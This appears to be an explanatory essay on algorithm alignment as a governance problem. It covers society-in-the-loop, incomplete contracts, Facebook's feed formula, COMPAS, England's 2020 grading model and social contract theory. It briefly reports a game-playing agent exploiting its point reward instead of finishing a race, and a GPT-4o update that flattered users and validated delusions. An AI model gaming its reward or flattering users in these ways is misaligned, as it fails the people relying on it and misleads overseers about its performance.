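# Aligning algorithms with society as a governance problem: society-in-the-loop and incomplete contracts

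## Deployed algorithms and the values their objectives left out

Aligning an algorithm with society means getting an automated system to act in line with what the people it affects care about, including people who neither built it nor chose to use it. Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem, in which one person hires another for a job but cannot write down everything that matters about how to do it. The problem became pressing in computing during the 2010s, as companies and public bodies began to use algorithms to choose the news people read, rate borrowers and advise criminal courts.

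Two papers from the late 2010s treat the values left out of an algorithm's objective as a governance problem of who decides what the algorithm is for and who answers for that decision. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) proposes that the affected society should set and monitor the values an algorithm serves, under an "algorithmic social contract." *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an algorithm's instructions to a contract with gaps, which works between people only because law and custom fill the gaps.

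### Objectives, proxies and stakeholders

An objective function is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise or minimise. A spam filter, for example, might be trained to minimise the number of emails it sorts wrongly. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, engineers call the objective function the reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored. The system learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

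Points in that game were a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of what people care about (here, winning). A more common example is using clicks to measure satisfaction. One proxy can also lead to another. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) traces how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in a recommender system, then a count of daily active users at the company, and then quarterly revenue in the market, by which point nobody is measuring connection.

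A stakeholder is anyone whose interests an algorithm's decisions affect, whether or not they use or own it. Pedestrians, for example, are stakeholders in self-driving cars. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Rahwan gives the example that if makers of self-driving cars put passengers' safety first because passengers pay, pedestrians may bear more of the risk.

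Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds an objective from people's judgements. Developers show people pairs of answers from a chatbot and ask which is better. They fit a second program, the reward model, to those choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The method suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. The resulting objective is still a proxy, since what people approve of when they see an answer may differ from what serves them. It also pools the judgements of many people who may disagree.

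### Facebook's change of goal

In 2021, Facebook's nearly three billion users spent most of their time on the platform in News Feed, a scrolling list of posts. The company had always decided for itself what the feed was for. Facebook's *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016) stated that the top priority was keeping people connected to the people, places and things they wanted to be connected to, starting with their friends. In practice, the ranking relied on counts of reactions, comments and shares.

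In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing the goal he gave his product teams from helping people find "relevant content" to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* how the ranking would change. The system would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and show those higher. Posts from friends and family would rank above those from publishers and businesses, whose reach would probably fall. Posts that goaded people into commenting would not count as meaningful, and Facebook would keep demoting them.

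Facebook then had to turn "meaningful" into a number. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation drawing on internal documents, describe the point system. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a message earned thirty. Multipliers then adjusted the score according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The scoring did not distinguish quarrels from conversations, so one furious paragraph under a post could count for as much as thirty likes.

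Facebook said it made the change because research on well-being suggested that passive watching, especially of video, was worse for people than talking to each other. The other reason, given internally, was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The new formula worked by that standard. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. According to one memo, users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant ones, which was what the change was meant to encourage.

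In surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. Company researchers found that misinformation and violent content were far too common among reshared posts, which the formula rewarded. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or perform poorly. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to suit the algorithm. If that is true, the algorithm also affected voters who had never opened a Facebook account, which is an externality in the strict sense.

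Publishers and parties had a stake in the matter, so their accounts call for some caution. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had just dropped 13%. A Facebook spokesman answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed, which is true but doesn't settle whether the change made them worse. The memos are good evidence that the company's own data scientists concluded that the formula had unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and told their superiors, but they are not a controlled measurement of the effect on politics.

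Facebook corrected the problem slowly and only in part. Staff focused on one component of the formula, a boost for posts that the system predicted people would share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests on civic and health posts showed that cutting the boost reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook cut it for those topics in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but not to a launch "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". His condition made the fix depend on MSI, the score for meaningful social interactions, which was the measure that needed fixing. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still describes its ranking as a prediction of what is meaningful to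 each user, based on likes, comments, reshares and views.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Facebook's formula counted what people did. OpenAI's problem in April 2025 came from counting what people said they liked, which seems like a safer measure.

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated such models. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave) and whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the model's behaviour.

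The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the primary signal that had been holding flattery in check. It also suspected that the model's memory of past chats made the problem worse in some cases. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that it would support delusions and destructive ideas. The update put ChatGPT's users at risk, especially those who came for personal advice, a use that OpenAI said it had not focused on.

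OpenAI's tests before launch had looked fine, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against good test results. It launched the model on the basis of those results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

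OpenAI corrected the problem within days. It began rolling out the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had noticed that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives before every chat. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. Facebook took years to make smaller corrections. The most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI had a working older version and little to lose by restoring it, whereas Facebook's fixes threatened the engagement that the company depended on.

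In both cases the company that set the objective also decided whether it had failed. Outside complaints mattered, but nobody outside the company had a formal part in the decision. OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, comes close to conceding that this is a problem. It says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that a single default cannot capture every preference. Alongside the technical fixes, it mentions looking for ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the model's default behaviour.

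### COMPAS and the conflict between fair scores

It is easy to imagine a better proxy for Facebook or OpenAI, such as whether people say a month later that they are glad of what they read. The dispute over COMPAS is harder to resolve because much of it would remain even if every measurement were perfect.

The company Northpointe designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help prison and probation services place and treat offenders. The tool uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce scores from one to ten for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those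 who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a low score. Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing regardless of race, because about the same proportion of black and white high scorers reoffended.

Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, went back to the Broward County data and confirmed both findings, and then showed that the one follows from the other. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

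- the base rate *p*, the share of the group who reoffend;
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend;
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag;
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people who do not reoffend whom the score flags anyway.

Simple counting ties them together:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

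Northpointe's standard, called predictive parity, requires an equal PPV in both groups. ProPublica's, called error rate balance, requires an equal FPR and an equal FNR. It follows from the equation that if the base rates differ, the two groups cannot have equal values of all three measures, except in trivial cases such as a score that never errs. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

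For example, suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend. In each group, the score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged, if 60% of them reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
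| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

The score labels 40% of the people in group A who will not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 17% in group B. Yet it identifies the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the people it flags are equally likely to reoffend in either group.

A county could try to close that gap in either of two ways, but each would create a different unfairness. It could flag more of the harmless people in group B, until 280 of the 700 were flagged. Only 180 of the 460 people flagged in group B would then reoffend, so a flag there would be right 39% of the time instead of 60%. Or the county could keep flags right 60% of the time and flag fewer people in group A. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 17% this way would reduce the share of reoffenders caught there from 60% to about 26%.

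The gap has consequences when a label carries a penalty. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule that gives people flagged as high-risk the longer of two terms. The average difference in sentence between harmless people in the two groups then equals the difference between the terms multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With terms of one year and three years, harmless people in group A would serve about five and a half months more, on average, than those in group B.

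Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had reached a more general result that covers scores expressing a probability as well as yes-or-no flags. They set out three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, about 30% of the people given a score of 30% reoffend. Balance for the negative class means that people who do not reoffend get the same average score in both groups. Balance for the positive class means the same for people who do reoffend. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates, and that a score can come close to meeting all three only if it comes close to one of those two cases.

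The proof assumes that the designer already knows the true probability of reoffending for every combination of facts on file, so a larger sample or a better model would not change the result. It also applies to human judges who sort people into risk categories by experience.

Better data could still help, because recidivism in this literature generally means a new arrest, as it does for Kleinberg and colleagues, and arrest is a proxy for crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates is an artefact, and correcting for it would shrink the conflict. The conflict would disappear only if the true rates turned out to be equal. Otherwise someone has to choose between the two standards. Northpointe's suits a judge who wants to know what a score means, while ProPublica's suits a defendant who will not reoffend and wants the same chance as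 anyone else of escaping the high-risk label. Statistics can be used to describe what is lost under either standard, but not to decide which of these people has the better claim.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin had an early chance to address this problem in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned the rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process because the formula was secret and he could not check it, the score described groups rather than him, and it took his sex into account.

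The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis without dissent, holding that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may the score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report to a court containing a score must also carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, that some studies have raised the question of whether scores rate minority offenders too high, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge had given the score little or no weight and said he would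 have imposed the same sentence without it.

The justices knew of ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's objection to it. They did not say which standard of fairness a score should meet, and Loomis had not asked them to, since he brought no equal protection claim. So nobody corrected COMPAS the way OpenAI corrected GPT-4o. The court left the correction to individual judges, who would read that the score might be unfair to minorities and have to guess by how much, without access to the weights.

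### Bad drafting or missing authority

Rahwan's paper and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper discuss a partly different set of failures. Rahwan cites web searches for names common among African Americans, which brought up adverts suggesting an arrest record. He also cites the "filter bubbles" that news recommendation can create, prices that vary with what a seller knows about the buyer, and predictive policing and credit scoring that make poverty harder to escape. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Google software that tagged black people in photographs as gorillas, and engagement ranking at Facebook, where optimising for clicks may have lost the company its users' longer-term interest. Both papers refer to the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, though Rahwan does not name COMPAS. The internal record of Facebook's 2018 change became public only in 2021, and the GPT-4o update came in 2025.

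Some of these failures look like plain mistakes. Nobody at Google wanted the gorilla tags, and nobody outside would have defended them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that misalignment is sometimes just a design error, but they are more interested in cases that careful design would not have prevented, because no designer can foresee every situation or put a number on everything that matters in it. Rahwan instead distinguishes systems like an autopilot, where the supervising pilot serves a goal that everyone on board shares, from systems like a news feed or a risk score, where people disagree about which values should count and who should be made worse off. More careful design would not settle that disagreement, because the designer is only one party to it. Edelman and colleagues similarly argue that a system can do exactly what the organisation operating it intends and still do harm,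 if those intentions conflict with what other people need.

The cases can be sorted by whether a perfect statement of what the designer wanted would have ended the complaint. For GPT-4o it mostly would have, since OpenAI had already written that it did not want the model to flatter users, although that leaves open who should decide how a model with 500 million users treats them. A better measure of meaningful interaction would have improved Facebook for its users, but a Polish voter would still have had no say in how much political rancour was acceptable in exchange for more comments. With COMPAS there was no single goal to state, because the people affected had incompatible claims and no one had the job of deciding between them. The first question to ask before repairing any such failure is therefore whether somebody wrote the objective badly or nobody was entitled to decide what it should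 be.

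## Society-in-the-loop: human oversight plus a social contract

Rahwan, a computer scientist then at the MIT Media Lab, considered the cases where nobody is entitled to decide an algorithm's goal. He started from an engineering practice called human-in-the-loop control and argued that it works only where people already agree on the goal. Joi Ito, who then ran the Media Lab, wrote that Rahwan was the first person he had heard use the term "society-in-the-loop machine learning." Rahwan set out the idea in a 2016 online essay and expanded it into the 2017 paper.

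### The two jobs of the human in the loop

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person supervises an automated process and can correct it. The idea comes from research on supervisory control, in which a computer runs a process while an operator monitors its reports and occasionally gives it instructions. Machine learning researchers later used "human-in-the-loop" for people who help a system learn, including anyone who marks an email as spam.

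Rahwan is more interested in people who keep a system in check, whose job is both to catch misbehaviour and to be accountable for it. A credit-scoring system might turn down an adult because someone mistyped her age, and a clerk who saw her photograph could spot the mistake. The operator of an armed drone might notice that the software has mistaken a civilian for a combatant, and override it. A person who will bear the consequences of a harmful mistake has a reason to prevent it, and other people then have some reason to trust the system. Rahwan sees no alternative to holding a human accountable until someone finds a way to punish algorithms.

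The person accountable for a system's mistakes need not be the person who can stop them. Rahwan counts the programmers who spend years developing a self-driving car as humans in a very slow loop. They can be held accountable for a crash, but they cannot stop it as it happens.

### The equation and its premises

Society-in-the-loop (SITL) extends human-in-the-loop (HITL) control so that the affected society sets, negotiates and monitors the values a system serves. Rahwan sums it up as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract." The HITL part means that people must still catch errors and answer for them. The social contract is an idea from political philosophy, where it means an agreement, real or imagined, that justifies a government's power over its citizens. In an algorithmic social contract, stakeholders agree on which values count and who gains and who loses, and algorithms carry out the agreement.

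Rahwan models this on the relation between a government and its citizens. Citizens vote, answer opinion polls and join campaigns. They leave the details of governing to officials, but they can replace the people in charge. He wants similar channels between the public and any algorithm that has comparable power over people's lives, whether a state or a company runs it.

His argument has three steps:

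1. An operator oversees a system on behalf of goals that everyone affected shares, such as landing a plane safely.
2. Systems with a broad impact, such as the software in millions of self-driving cars or the news feeds of millions of voters, serve goals that people dispute.
3. For these systems, society must therefore settle the trade-offs between values, such as privacy and security, and decide which groups get the benefits and which bear the costs.

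An operator needs a goal that somebody has fixed in advance, but not necessarily one that everyone shares, so the claim about operators is too strong. People disagree bitterly about war and sentencing, yet a drone operator can still recognise a civilian, and a Wisconsin judge can still overrule a COMPAS score. The clerk with the photograph can correct an applicant's age but has no say in how much a lender should count youth against applicants. The weaker claim is enough for Rahwan's purpose, because enforcing a disputed goal gives the people who reject it no reason to accept it.

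Rahwan says that his framework becomes relevant when the scope of a system's inputs and outputs is very broad, but he sets no threshold, and people don't always disagree about broad systems. A spam filter may serve a huge number of people who nearly all want the same thing from it, while the disputed COMPAS scores that ProPublica analysed came from a single county. Rahwan uses the armed drone to illustrate the work of an operator, but he also lists the acceptable degree of collateral damage in autonomous warfare among the questions for society. Both make sense, since the operator judges one strike and society would be judging the rule for all of them. A better test is whether people's interests conflict over the rule. Breadth matters mainly because it brings in more groups and makes the system harder to avoid.

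The premises don't fully support the conclusion, because a carmaker or a panel of experts could set the balance of risks instead. Rahwan's argument against leaving it to the carmaker is that those who govern through algorithms have interests of their own. His case against leaving it to experts depends on the moral claim that people who bear the burdens of a decision should have a share in making it, and theories of the social contract differ over what would count as their consent. It's also unclear which society should decide when a company sells the same car in fifty countries.

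### Three gaps in the loop

In a working loop, people would state the values they expect an algorithm to respect, turn those values into trade-offs that the affected groups can accept, and check whether the algorithm keeps to them. Rahwan finds a gap at each step.

A cultural divide makes values hard to state. Lawyers, ethicists and media scholars are good at spotting how a system might violate a right or a principle, but they can't always state their expectations in terms an engineer can implement. Rahwan suggests several partial remedies. One is online surveys, which he and his colleagues had used to collect more than 30 million decisions about dilemmas for self-driving cars. Another is software that gauges from social media how people react to an algorithm's moral violations. This would avoid the need for a poll, but outrage on social media is a proxy for people's values, and frequent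 posters would count for more than other people.

The gap in the middle concerns externalities and trade-offs, such as the risk that self-driving cars may shift from passengers to pedestrians. To see what is at stake, suppose that a carmaker can choose between two settings, with these yearly deaths across its fleet:

| | Passengers killed | Pedestrians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 10 | 30 | 40 |
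| Setting B | 14 | 20 | 34 |

Setting B saves six lives overall, but four more passengers die than under setting A. A company competing for buyers has a reason to choose setting A, and the ten extra pedestrian deaths don't appear in its accounts.

In practice, nobody has such a table. Harm to pedestrians may result from a long chain of causes or from code that people can't interpret, and a car that learns from experience may drift from the balance its programmers chose. Rahwan compares this with speed limits. A limit of zero would prevent every accident but make driving pointless, so regulators look for a limit the public will tolerate and adjust it as they learn. But a speed limit is one number, while a car's software involves many design choices, any of which might shift risk from one group to another.

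Even with an accurate table, passengers and pedestrians would still have to negotiate which setting to choose, or accept some procedure for deciding between them. Rahwan points to two candidates: mathematical methods for combining many people's preferences, and the thought experiment of choosing a rule without knowing whether one will be the passenger or the pedestrian. He doesn't say which should prevail if they give different results.

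The last gap is in checking compliance. Engineers can't always describe a system's behaviour in terms that ethicists and lawyers can assess, and the two sides may mean different things by "fairness," as with COMPAS. Publishing the source code would be of limited help, because discrimination often arises from how an algorithm interacts with data. Rahwan would judge algorithms by what they do, as we judge people, and he imagines professional auditors who test them. A system can also change the values its overseers use to assess it. Smartphones, for example, were so useful that they changed what people regard as private.

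Society oversees algorithms much more slowly than an operator does. It can't review each time a car brakes, so it sets standing rules, which people need time to debate, adopt and see the effects of. Rahwan says the process is more like public feedback on regulations and legislation than feedback on frequent small decisions. He expects better data to shorten the time between finding a problem and changing the policy. Until then, an algorithm can do a lot of harm between reviews, as Facebook's 2018 formula did even with the company's own researchers watching it. Hurrying also has risks, and Rahwan's project page at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin raises the possibility of over-regulation of adaptive systems backfiring.

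### Lippmann's objection

Rahwan takes the main objection to his proposal from Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who argued in *The Phantom Public* in the 1920s that democracies expect too much of public opinion. Nobody can be well informed about every policy question. A doctor who understands medicine is a layman on interest rates. Public opinion, Lippmann wrote, "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle." He thought the public should keep a check on the use of state power and rely on experts and journalists with opposing views to explain the issues.

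Rahwan accepts much of this but says that Lippmann overlooked the public's role in shaping moral values and norms. Experts can influence those values by supplying facts, for example about exercise and health, but they can't dictate them. The values should in turn shape the measures people use to judge experts and algorithms. Rahwan wrote of building society's "judgment" into algorithms in his 2016 essay, but changed the word to "values" in the 2017 paper.

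The reply works well for the first part of the loop, where people say what matters to them, but less well for the negotiation that follows, because bargaining and settling are among the things Lippmann says public opinion can't do. Most people can say that pedestrians' lives matter as much as passengers' lives. To choose between two braking systems, they would also need to know what each does, which makes the choice partly technical. Rahwan needs a body that can bargain on the public's behalf, and his paper calls for such institutions without designing one.

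### Neighbouring ideas and later uses

Value-sensitive design, a family of methods dating from the 1990s, is also meant to build human values into technology. Rahwan recommends using it to help state values. But a design team can consult stakeholders carefully and still keep the final decision, whereas a social contract would bind the team to terms that others helped set.

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly uses the term "algorithmic regulation" for governing by data. In his account, it requires a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of progress towards it, algorithms that adjust to new data, and periodic checks that the algorithms are correct. Rahwan agrees with all of this but adds that identifying and negotiating the desired outcome is itself a hard problem. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019), an early review, presents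 the two ideas side by side and identifies voting and negotiation over trade-offs as the distinctive part of Rahwan's.

The social contract has often dropped out as the term has spread. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, uses "society-in-the-loop" for the widest of four design approaches; the other three keep a human, an organisation or an "ecosystem" of connected systems in the loop. In Xu's usage, the term means taking account of society's values at every stage of a system's life. Xu lists six ways to do this, including design thinking and organisational redesign, but none is a procedure for settling a conflict between stakeholders. *Beyond the Interface* (2026) applies the term to user-experience design, which is even further from a contract among citizens.

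Other recent work develops the loop. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) treats AI governance as a control engineering problem, with institutions as the supervisory controller. But a controller needs a target, which Rahwan's social contract was meant to supply. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) proposes "Machine–Society–Human" loops for generative AI because society shapes a model through its training text and the model then helps shape culture. Rahwan made the same point on a smaller scale about smartphones and privacy. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) calls its framework "society-centered" and comes closer to his political concern. Its questions are whom a system affects, what harm officials track, where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct the system.

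### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 England put much of Rahwan's loop into practice, though not under that name. A public body asked people what a grading algorithm should aim for, built the algorithm, tested it for bias, and withdrew it four days after the results came out.

On 18 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. They included A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and universities use to select students. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had advised that socially distanced exams were the best option. Williamson instead directed it to arrange calculated grades and, as far as possible, to keep their distribution similar to that of earlier years.

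Ofqual consulted the public from 15 to 29 April. Its *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) reports 12,623 responses. Of those who answered the question, 89% agreed with the aims of the statistical method. These aims included giving students the grades they would most likely have achieved and protecting them from systematic disadvantage.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. Teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Using the proposed grades unchanged would have raised the share of A-level entries with an A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, so the model relied mostly on the rankings. It used a school's past results in a subject, adjusted for the earlier attainment of the current students, to predict how many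 of each grade the school should get, then assigned them in rank order. If it predicted one A* and four As for a class of 20, the top-ranked student got the A* and the next four got As, whatever grades their teacher had proposed. In very small classes, where the statistics were unreliable, students received the grades their teachers had proposed.

Students received their results on 13 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the model had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers proposed, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. While 96.4% of the grades were within one grade of the teacher's, a student could lose a university place over one grade. Most students took several subjects, so the share of students affected was larger than 39.1%. Ofqual's counts imply that about two-thirds of A-level students had at least one grade lowered.

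Protests followed. Williamson promised that students could appeal on the basis of their mock exams, but Ofqual withdrew its guidance on such appeals on 15 August, as Research Professional News reported in *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades* (2020). On 17 August the authorities gave up the calculated grades and decided that each student would get the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

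Many people believed that the model had favoured the better-off. The figures are mixed:

| Type of school or college | Teachers' grades lowered | Change in share of A and A* grades since 2019, using the model | The same change after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) schools | 33.8% | +5.4 points | +17.1 points |
| Comprehensive schools | 41.2% | +2.7 points | +13.2 points |
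| Sixth-form colleges | 39.8% | +0.2 points | +9.7 points |
| Further education colleges | 45.6% | +1.5 points | +11.6 points |

Private schools benefited from the model partly because they had more small classes, whose grades it did not adjust. Yet their lead over sixth-form colleges grew more after the reversal than it had under the model. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) compared students rather than schools and found similar levels of adjustment across social groups. The differences were larger for better-off students at the top grades and for poorer students at lower grades.

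The statement of values seemed to have gone well, but the aims were so general that they were easy to agree with. Ofqual expected the aims to conflict and planned to look for the best balance when they did. The requirement to keep the national distribution steady came from the minister's direction, so respondents could comment on it but not remove it. The consultation also came after the minister had decided to cancel exams.

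Agreement was much weaker on the trade-offs. Only 54% of those who answered agreed that relying on a school's past results, given its students' earlier attainment, was likely to be fairest, and 33% disagreed. Fewer, 45%, agreed with ignoring whether a school's results had been rising or falling, and 27% disagreed. These questions came closest to the issue of who should be disadvantaged to keep national standards steady, since a strong student might lose a grade because of their school's poor past results. Respondents pointed this out at the time, and an exam board warned that a gap between teachers' estimates and the final results could damage public confidence. Students made up about 15% of respondents, and Ofqual acknowledged that the responses were not necessarily representative of any group.

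Checking compliance failed in a different way, because the checks measured fairness between groups while students were complaining about what had happened to them personally. Ofqual tested the model and found no widening of attainment gaps between groups. It knew the model might misjudge bright students in schools with low past results, but it estimated that this affected about 0.2% of grades and left appeals to correct them. The Office for Statistics Regulation's 2021 review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, found little human review of individual results before their release. Where regulators had tested whether the public would accept the approach, they had mostly asked about the process rather than its effect on individuals.

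The failure was therefore mainly in negotiating trade-offs. The public had endorsed the system's benefits, but nobody had obtained the agreement of the students it would disadvantage. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, was more pessimistic in a written statement to Parliament's Education Committee (2020). He said the system had lost public confidence while working exactly as intended, and that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. In his view, people will reject any grading process that gives them no chance to affect the outcome by sitting a fair test. If he is right, negotiating the trade-offs better would not have saved the system, because the public mainly objected to having such a model at all.

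Taylor's evidence is that similar models also failed in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which counts against blaming a detail of the English design. But all four nations used schools' past results without much public discussion beforehand of what this would mean for students, so the comparison can't distinguish his explanation from a failure to negotiate. The Office for Statistics Regulation agrees that any such model would have struggled, but thinks more openness about the limits of the statistics might have helped.

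Rahwan also expects the human in the loop to be answerable, but in this case it was hard to say who was. Ofqual said that the minister had chosen the policy and that carrying it out was "entirely down to Ofqual," but also blamed everyone who had failed to design an acceptable system. Public anger still got the algorithm corrected within days, far faster than legislation would have. The correction had its own externality, because the students of 2021, who had no part in the decision, would have to compete for some of the same opportunities against people with unusually high grades.

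## Actual consent, hypothetical agreement and bargaining as bases for the contract

Society-in-the-loop adds a social contract to human oversight, but philosophers have meant very different things by "social contract". Rahwan names Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Gauthier as thinkers who refined one idea over three centuries. They disagree, however, about why anyone should have to accept a government's decisions, and their answers would put different duties on whoever runs an algorithm. A lender that uses software to score credit applicants can serve as a test case.

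### Six kinds of social contract

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them live in fear of one another. They escape this fear by agreeing to obey a sovereign who can punish anyone who breaks a promise. The sovereign promises nothing in return, and Hobbes thought that an agreement made out of fear was still binding. By Hobbes's standard, a lender would only have to apply its rules reliably and leave people better off than they would be with no credit system.

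John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that legitimate power depends on the actual consent of the people under it. They entrust it to a government and can take it back if the government abuses it. On this view, the lender would need each applicant's permission before scoring them, and would have to give those who refused another way to apply, such as an interview with a loan officer.

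Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), made the citizens sovereign. They legislate by asking what is good for the community, which he called the general will, rather than by adding up their private wants. On this view, the lender would have to put its scoring rule to a public vote, and people would vote for the rule they thought best for everyone, whether or not it would get them a loan. Rahwan describes society-in-the-loop as an attempt to embed the general will in an algorithmic contract, although people could easily answer the surveys he recommends by stating their private wants instead.

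In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society under fair conditions, behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own class, race, sex and talents. They can't rig the principles because they don't know what would be to their advantage. Rawls argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties, then allow inequalities only if the better positions were open to everyone and the arrangement did the most for the worst-off. Under this test, the lender would have to show that people would accept its rule without knowing whether they would apply with savings or with debts.

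In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposes that an act is permissible if it can be justified by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) lists Scanlon's three limits on the reasons for rejecting a principle. They must be personal (about what the principle does to someone), individual (one person's, not a group's total) and generic (shared by anyone in that position). Because the reasons must be individual, slightly cheaper loans for a million customers would not outweigh the objection of one person whom a crude rule shuts out of credit for years. The lender would have to justify the rule to each kind of applicant it refused, and could not do so by citing its total lending.

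David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), assumed only that people are rational and pursue their own interests. They accept limits on their behaviour because they gain from cooperating, and they bargain over how to divide the gains. A rational bargain minimises the largest concession anyone makes, measured as a share of the most that person could have hoped to gain. The lender would have to show that applicants and shareholders both do better with the system than without it, and that rational bargainers would accept how the gains are split between them.

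### Missing signatures, closed exits and private sovereigns

Locke argued that people who never signed a social contract still consent to it tacitly, even by travelling on a country's roads. David Hume objected in 1748 that this is like saying a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, when he was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Terms of service are slightly better as a basis for consent, since users click to accept them. But pedestrians accept no terms before they encounter a self-driving car, and accepting a lender's terms means little when someone badly needs the loan.

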